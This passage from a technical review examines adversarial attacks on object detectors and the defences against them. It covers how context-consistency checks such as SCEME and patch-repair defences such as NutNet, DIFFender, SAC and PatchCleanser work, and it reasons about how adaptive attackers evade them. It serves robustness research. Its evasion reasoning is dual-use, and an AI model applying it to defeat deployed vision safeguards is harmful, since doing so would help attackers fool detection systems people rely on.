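where rᵢ holds the features of region i and wⱼᵢ its weight. Suppose the target has a weight of 0.2 in the person's message. If noise changes one of the target's features by 0.5, the corresponding entry in the message changes by 0.1, even if no pixel on the person has changed. The person's context profile then changes too, through the gate values. The scene node offers a third route, because it describes the whole image, including the box.

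These connections can also work against the attacker, as when noise on a horse made SCEME flag the person beside it. ADC's objective includes the reconstruction errors of all regions, so it can search for noise on the target that doesn't cause other regions to be flagged.

The attacker can also leave the surroundings unchanged and adapt the target to them. For a gate value of 0.9, the contributions of the incoming message and the target's own features must total about 2.2. If the message from the surroundings contributes −1, the target's features must contribute about 3.2. The same features must also produce the false label and be easy for the autoencoder to copy. Noise in the surroundings could make these requirements easier to meet together by changing the message, which is one way a larger perturbed region might help the attacker.

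An attacker who controls the box also controls most of the content of the proposed regions on the object, so the attack can change these regions together and get the same false label assigned to all of them.

Confined noise may even make SCEME's alarm less likely, because one suspicious region is enough to trigger it. Noise over the whole image disturbs every region directly, while noise in the box leaves distant regions closer to their clean state. This would fit the higher bypass rates on COCO, whose photographs contain more objects. For hiding, the fooling rate was the same in both conditions, so selection of easy cases is unlikely to explain the result there if the repeated 90.82% is correct. The published results do not show which regions triggered the alarms, and that information would help to test this explanation.

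### A table in the car park

In one of Yin and colleagues' examples, the attacker wanted the detector to label a car as a TV monitor. With noise across the whole image, the detector reported a monitor and also a table where the car park was. In a second example, the false label was "bicycle", and the detector also reported a person overlapping the supposed bicycle. Yin and colleagues interpret the table and the person as making the scene more consistent and so helping the attacks pass the defence.

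These objects resemble the helper objects of the context-aware attacks described earlier, but no attack plan included them. The plan specified the true label everywhere outside the target, so the classification loss penalised detecting a table. The table presumably appeared because the noise that improved the context profiles also changed how the detector classified the background.

It is less clear whether the table helped the attack. Once the detector reports a table, SCEME checks that region with the autoencoder for tables, so the new object could itself trigger an alarm. Yin and colleagues don't report how often such objects appeared, or whether attacks with them passed more often than attacks without them. Two selected examples are not enough to establish that the attack needs a matching scene. The results for perturbations confined to the box suggest that the attack doesn't need to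 change the surrounding pixels. New objects may still have appeared outside the box in those tests, since noise inside it can affect other regions.

### Why crowded scenes are harder

On COCO, ADC's joint success rate tended to fall as the number of objects in the photograph rose. Yin and colleagues suspect that having more objects makes it harder to change the target and all the others in a consistent way. If so, the surroundings can make the attack harder even when the attacker is free to alter them.

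SCEME's alarm rule could produce the same trend even if the objects fit together equally well in every photograph. A photograph with more objects usually has more regions to check, and a single high reconstruction error is enough to flag it. If so, clean photographs with many objects should also cause more false alarms. Comparing the bypass rate with the share of clean photographs that pass, for each number of objects, would show how much of the trend comes from the attack itself.

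A lower fooling rate may also contribute. Objects in crowded photographs are often smaller, which leaves a confined attack fewer pixels and may make the target harder to relabel. The trend is reported only for the product of the fooling and bypass rates, so it is unclear which of them fell.

### Tests on newer systems

No study seems to have repeated the comparison of box-only and whole-image noise against SCEME or a similar defence on a current detector. In later work, Bao and colleagues vary which labels the attack changes, but not where the noise may lie. Navaratnarajah and colleagues vary the location on newer detectors, but without a context defence. Their single-step perturbations removed detections far more often on YOLOv11 than on RT-DETR, so ADC's figures for Faster R-CNN may not carry over to other detectors.

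The defence in *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, which looks for disagreement between an object detector and a segmentation model, is meant to work wherever the noise lies. An object counts as matched if the two models agree on both its position and its label. Let C_det be the share of the detector's objects with a match, and C_seg the share of the segmentation model's objects with one. The consistency score is

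C = 2·C_det·C_seg / (C_det + C_seg),

and the defence flags an image when the score is too low.

The main tests used 1,000 street photographs and 30 pairs of models. The attack was PGD with 40 steps and a per-pixel limit of 16, computed on one model at a time. The defence's ROC-AUC exceeded 0.85 for every pair and 0.95 for most. Noise computed on a version of Faster R-CNN reduced that detector's mean average precision from 30.2 to 0.18 and a segmentation model's from 19.8 to 1.5. Both models failed, but in different ways, and the defence's score revealed the disagreement between them.

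This attack disrupted detections across the image, whereas ADC is meant to change one object. Suppose both models find the same ten objects, and an attacker changes the label of one in the detector's output but not in the other model's. Nine objects still match, so C is 0.9. The attacked image would pass even at a threshold of 0.75, which the paper describes as high enough to cause false alarms. If the scene had only two objects, C would fall to 0.5 and the same threshold would catch the attack.

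The score therefore depends on how many detections change, wherever the altered pixels lie. The paper reports that the defence detected a physical patch aimed at traffic signs, so it can respond to local attacks in some scenes. But the paper's main tests did not include an attacker who tries to make the two models agree on a false label, as ADC tries to do with the detector and the autoencoders.

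## Does the answer hold for defences that repaint part of the image?

SCEME reconstructs features and raises an alarm. Other defences work on the pixels. They look for a region that seems tampered with, remove it and pass the altered image to the model. Some also fill the gap with new pixels. An attack confined to one patch leaves these defences plenty of unaltered image to work from, whereas faint noise over the whole image leaves none. Many experiments support the claim about patches, but the claim about whole-image noise is mostly inferred from how the methods work.

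### Locating, masking and filling

Kang, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *DIFFender*, use a diffusion model, an image generator that has learned to remove random noise from pictures. An earlier defence, DiffPure, adds random noise to an entire image and lets such a model clean it, which is meant to wash out an adversarial perturbation. Kang and colleagues found that this fails on patches. On a scale from 0 to 1, noise levels of 0.15 and 0.5 left the patch in place, and levels of 0.7 and 0.9 destroyed the structure of the scene. But at about 0.5 the model preserved the background and struggled with the patch, so two cleaned copies of one image differed most where the patch lay. DIFFender exploits that difference:

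1. **Locating.** It adds noise at level 0.5 and predicts the clean image twice, once with a text prompt such as "adversarial" and once with no text. It does this three times and averages the differences.
2. **Masking.** A threshold turns the average difference into a mask. DIFFender then smooths the mask and enlarges it a little, so that it covers the patch's edges.
3. **Filling.** The diffusion model paints the masked region afresh, guided by the rest of the image and a second prompt, such as "clean".

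Kang and colleagues suggest that the patch stands out either because its pattern is more complex than anything in real photographs or because it is a meaningful sticker in a place where it does not belong. In the second case, DIFFender's locating step would be a kind of context check.

NutNet, the defence that Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *I Don’t Know You, But I Can Catch You*, propose for detectors, uses a tiny autoencoder with about 5,000 parameters:

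1. **Locating.** It cuts a 416 × 416 image into 1,024 blocks of 13 × 13 pixels and copies each block separately. A block is suspicious if its average reconstruction error exceeds a threshold.
2. **Masking.** Inside suspicious blocks, NutNet masks only the pixels whose own error exceeds a second threshold, so the mask can follow the patch's outline.
3. **Filling.** It paints the masked pixels grey.

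An autoencoder trained only on clean images tends to learn to copy anything, including patches. NutNet therefore also trains its autoencoder on images with blocks of random noise pasted in, so that it learns to return noise for those instead of a faithful copy.

Lin and colleagues also tried filling the gaps with a generative model instead of grey. On YOLOv2, with a patch on each person, the average precision for people was 31.0 without a defence, 75.9 with grey filling and 80.3 with repainting, so most of the improvement evidently came from removing the patch. Across four kinds of patch, repainting added about four points over grey filling and cut the speed from about 41 to 18 images per second.

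SAC, the defence in *Segment and Complete* (Liu, Levine and colleagues, 2021), blanks out the suspected patch instead of repainting it. A segmentation network marks the pixels that look like a patch, and SAC then completes this mask by adding every square of a plausible size that nearly matches the marked area. If the network's mask differs from the true one on at most a fraction γ of the patch's area, the completed mask is certain to cover the whole patch. With a 100 × 100 patch and γ = 0.2, the network could miss 2,000 of the 10,000 pixels. The guarantee applies only to the mask, so the detector may still err on the blanked image.

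### The surroundings have to be sound

Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *DiffPAD*, state the common assumption most explicitly. They describe the attack as Karmon and colleagues did for a corner patch, with new pixels replacing those inside the patch and every other pixel staying clean. Fu and colleagues conclude that the information about the true label comes from the clean region, and that this region is therefore the best guide for the repair.

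DiffPAD shrinks the image, restores its resolution with a diffusion model and looks for the place that changed most, on the assumption that the attacker used a single square patch. To fill the gap, it repeatedly computes

x̃ = (M⊙y + ηx̂) / (M + η).

Here y is the image with the patch removed, M is 1 on visible pixels and 0 in the gap, and x̂ is the diffusion model's current estimate of the whole image. η is small when the visible pixels are considered reliable. The formula gives x̂ in the gap. If η = 0.01, it gives each visible pixel 99% of its existing value and 1% of the estimate. This is sensible if the visible pixels are clean, but it leaves any adversarial noise in them almost unchanged.

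*PAD* (Jing, Wang and colleagues, 2024) relies on a contrast between the patch and the rest of the image. One cue is that the patch has little to do with the meaning of the scene, and the other is that its pixels come from a different source. In its ablation, the second cue tended to work better on digital patches and the first on printed ones, because a camera records a printed patch together with its surroundings.

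### Results against patches

*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) independently compares defences on eleven detectors, none newer than YOLOv7 from 2022. The attacks used patches that hide people. The table gives the average precision for people, and its last column gives the time each defence takes.

| Defence | Mean over all tests | Lowest score | Time per image |
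|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7 | – | – |
| DIFFender | 56.2 | 12.0 | about 12 s |
| SAC | 60.9 | 20.6 | 0.04 s |
| PAD | 76.1 | 41.0 | about 30 s |
| NutNet | 76.5 | 55.8 | 0.07 s |

Locating the patches exactly mattered less than one might expect. NAPGuard traced them best, but NutNet, which was only average at this, left the fewest successful attacks. PAD lost its lead in outdoor and indoor photographs because it tended to mistake people for patches, which deleted the objects it was supposed to protect.

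Natural-looking patches were harder for the defences to find. Against one such patch, GNAP, the detectors scored 73.5 without a defence. SAC left the score unchanged, DIFFender lowered it to 67.5 and NutNet raised it to 80.5. GNAP is a weak attack, but the result fits the idea that these methods need a visible difference between the patch and ordinary image content.

The newer *AntiStyler* also locates and masks, looking for pixels with a "random" style. It criticizes earlier defences for running too slowly and for lowering performance on clean images. The clean losses that two of the earlier papers report are small, however:

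| Defence and detector | Clean image: without / with defence | Ordinary patch: without / with defence | Adaptive patch: with defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, Faster R-CNN | 49.0 / 49.0 | 14.4 / 45.0 | 44.0 |
| NutNet, YOLOv2 | 84.7 / 86.8 | 31.0 / 78.0 | 78.6 |
| NutNet, YOLOv3 | 96.1 / 95.1 | 20.6 / 83.7 | 76.9 |
| NutNet, YOLOv4 | 95.5 / 94.8 | 41.7 / 82.9 | 84.9 |

The SAC row covers all COCO categories and uses a 100 × 100 patch placed at a random location. The NutNet rows cover only people, and their adaptive column shows the more damaging of two versions of the attack.

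By these figures, an attacker who knows the defence gains very little. Patches designed to evade NutNet were much less effective against the detector itself. On YOLOv3 with no defence running, the patches that gave most weight to evasion left the score at 63.0, compared with 20.6 for an ordinary patch. Lin and colleagues found that the changes needed to fool the detector conflicted with those needed to get past the autoencoder throughout the search. ADC did not face this conflict against SCEME. One likely reason is that SCEME examines features, which many different pixel patterns can produce, while a patch that evades NutNet has to look like ordinary image content in every block.

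Independent tests are less favourable. Zheng and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks can substantially bypass existing defences. They found that SAC was easy to bypass, PAD was largely unaffected, and DIFFender held up better than NutNet. They attribute PAD's resistance to its large segmentation model and DIFFender's to the randomness of diffusion, since both make it hard to compute useful gradients. This makes an effective patch harder to find but does not show that none exists.

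The disagreement about SAC has more to do with the patches it was trained on than with adaptive attacks. In Lin and colleagues' tests on YOLOv3, SAC scored only 45.6 against an ordinary patch of a kind it may not have seen in training, and 43.7 against an adaptive one, so most of the failure occurred even when the attacker ignored SAC. When Zheng and colleagues retrained SAC on a wider range of patches, its score against the AdvCloak patch rose from 4.2 to 71.3, although AdvCloak was not in the new training set either.

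### A patch beside the object, or several patches

None of these methods needs to know where the target object is. The patch's position still matters to the attacker, however, because it determines how much of the object is visible after a successful repair. Lin and colleagues tested this on YOLOv2 by replacing adversarial patches on people with plain grey squares. When the patch's height was 0.2 times the diagonal of the person's box, the detector scored 76.2 with NutNet and 79.8 with grey squares. At 0.4 times the diagonal, it scored 34.4 and 33.4. NutNet had neutralized the pattern almost completely in both cases, but a large gap hides a person about as well as a solid object of the same size.

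A patch beside the object lacks this fallback, since removing it leaves the object fully visible. One would therefore expect masking to work especially well off the object. The closest test used a patch in the corner of COCO images, computed on YOLOv3 to suppress objects of every category:

| Detector | Clean: without / with NutNet | Corner patch: without / with NutNet |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 38.0 / 37.7 | 31.2 / 35.1 |
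| YOLOv3 | 51.3 / 49.4 | 29.9 / 43.8 |
| YOLOv4 | 49.9 / 48.5 | 42.5 / 44.0 |

NutNet recovered about two thirds of the loss on YOLOv3 but only a fifth on YOLOv4, so the expectation of near-complete recovery was too optimistic, at least for this patch. Fragments of the pattern may have remained, and the grey area may have covered other objects or useful context. Testing a grey square in the same corner would have distinguished between these explanations, but Lin and colleagues report that control only for patches on people. The size of the recovery is also uncertain, because another of their tables gives YOLOv3's undefended score under this attack as 20.4 instead of 29.9.

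Even so, masking is less sensitive to the patch's position than training a detector to ignore context. Lin and colleagues note that Saha and colleagues' defence works against patches in a corner but struggles when a patch overlaps the object.

DiffPAD searches for one square, so it would need changing to handle several patches, whereas NutNet judges each block separately and has no limit on the number of patches. Zheng and colleagues tested one, two and three patches on YOLOv3. NutNet scored 87.4, 84.0 and 82.1 respectively, and DIFFender scored 69.4, 67.2 and 68.0. The undefended score fell by five points between one patch and three, so the effect of extra patches was not specific to the defences.

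Li and colleagues, who developed PBCAT, point out that most defences target only patches, but adversarial textures can also cover most of an object's surface. A repair that removed all of the texture would have to reconstruct the object from its surroundings.

### PatchCleanser's guarantee

*PatchCleanser* (2021) protects image classifiers without having to locate the patch. It tries masks across the whole image, chosen so that at least one completely covers a patch of the assumed size, wherever the patch lies. For a 224-pixel-wide image and a 32-pixel-wide patch (2% of the area), 64-pixel-wide masks at six positions in each direction are enough, which makes 36 masks in total.

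The defence first classifies the image once under each mask. If all the predictions agree, it returns that label. If they disagree, it takes each mask that led to a minority label, adds each mask in the set in turn as a second mask, and classifies the image again. If the prediction stays the same under every second mask, the defence returns that minority label. If no minority label passes this test, it returns the majority label.

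If the classifier gives the true label for the clean image under every possible pair of masks, no single patch of the assumed size can change the result. Suppose a patch makes the classifier label a dog as a cat. One mask in the first round covers the patch and gives "dog", so the first-round labels cannot all be "cat". If "cat" is in the minority, adding the covering mask hides the patch and restores "dog", so the defence rejects "cat". If "cat" is in the majority, the covering mask gives the minority label "dog". Adding any second mask still gives "dog", because the patch is already hidden, so the defence returns "dog".

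The defender can check the condition for each clean test image without computing any attack. *PatchCleanser* reports that, on ImageNet, the defence classifies 83.9% of clean images correctly and guarantees the right label for 62.1% against a patch covering 2% of the pixels. It works with any classifier, whereas PatchGuard needs one with small receptive fields. The guarantee holds whether the patch is on or off the object.

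Every step of the argument requires a mask that removes all the altered pixels. With noise over the whole image, each masked copy still contains noise outside the mask. The classifier may then output "cat" under all 36 masks, in which case the defence would return "cat" after the first round. The guarantee doesn't rule this out. Two distant patches cause the same problem if no single mask covers both.

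### When the noise is everywhere

Experiments on the repair defences provide little evidence about whole-image noise, because researchers designed these defences for patches. In the closest test, Liu and colleagues made patches fainter while keeping them local. SAC, which was trained on patches with unrestricted pixel values, protected less well as the patches became hard to see, but it still helped considerably. They suggest training it on fainter patches to address this.

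If the noise is both faint and widespread, these defences would probably fail at the locating step, before they repaint anything. NutNet's pixel threshold was between 0.1 and 0.3 in the published tests. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, noise of at most 10 on the 255-point scale could add no more than about 0.04 to a pixel's error, even if the autoencoder removed the noise perfectly. That is too little to cross the threshold unless the error was already high. Lowering the threshold would also mask more clean pixels. If a defence did flag the noise everywhere, it would have to remove the entire image.

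An attacker could also combine a visible patch with faint noise elsewhere. The defence might find the patch and fill the gap, but DiffPAD's formula would preserve the noise outside the gap, and the fill would be based on those noisy pixels. No published test of these defences appears to try this combination. Cleaning the whole image first with a method like DiffPure, which was designed for faint noise, might remove the noise before the repair, though an adaptive attacker could prepare for that step too.

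Widening the noise therefore helps an attacker against both kinds of defence, but for different reasons. It gives the attacker more control over SCEME's context profiles, although ADC often succeeded without wider noise. In a repair defence, it removes the clean pixels the repair depends on. An attacker limited to a patch has to make the patch hard to recognize or, if it lies on the object, large enough that removing it also hides the object.
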